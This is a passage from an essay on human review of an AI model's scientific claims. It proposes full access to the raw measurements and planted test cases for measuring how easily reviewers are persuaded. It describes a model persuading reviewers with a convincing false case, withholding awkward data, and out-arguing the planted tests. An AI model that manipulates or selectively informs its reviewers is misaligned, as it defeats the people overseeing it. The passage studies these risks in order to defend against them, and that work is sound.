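Another objection is that reviewers may share the law's error. NASA's team had a correct satellite reading and an incorrect ground measurement, and the incorrect one looked more believable because it was normal. Reviewers should therefore examine a measurement that supports the law as closely as one that contradicts it, and they should have more than one independent source. British and Japanese stations in Antarctica had both recorded unusually low ozone by the time NASA processed its readings, but NASA's team did not have their data. Even people attached to a law can judge evidence fairly when it is easy to check, as the researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis did when they helped review its refutation.

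The hardest objection to answer is that a model may persuade reviewers with a wrong but convincing case. Human researchers have also done this without meaning to deceive. In 2002, chemists reported a stable version of an unusual ring-shaped ion. Two of the groups attached to the ring stuck out of its plane, which the chemists attributed to how the ions packed together in the crystal. Other chemists soon showed that the reported structure was missing two hydrogen atoms, and that the ion was a less interesting one. The original measurements made this easy to confirm.

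Access to the full measurements is therefore an important defence. A model should not choose which data its reviewers see, because leaving out awkward readings can stop a test from working. Spek notes that checkCIF's search for twinned crystals may fail if authors have removed the measurements that disagree most with their structure. Before reading the model's argument for a claim, reviewers could also decide which result would refute it.

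Overseers can measure how easily their reviewers are persuaded. CMS physicists add simulated signals to simulated data and repeat the whole analysis to see how often it finds the signals. Overseers could similarly mix planted cases into the review queue. Some would be false claims that a capable model has made as convincing as possible, and others would be real exceptions from less familiar parts of science. The share of each that reviewers accept would replace the assumed error rates in the calculation above. But a superhuman model might argue better than the model that wrote the planted claims, so reviewers could accept its false claims more often than the measured rate. If reviewers cannot test a claim in a way that the model is unable to influence, they should leave the claim open and keep to actions that are safe whether or not it is true.
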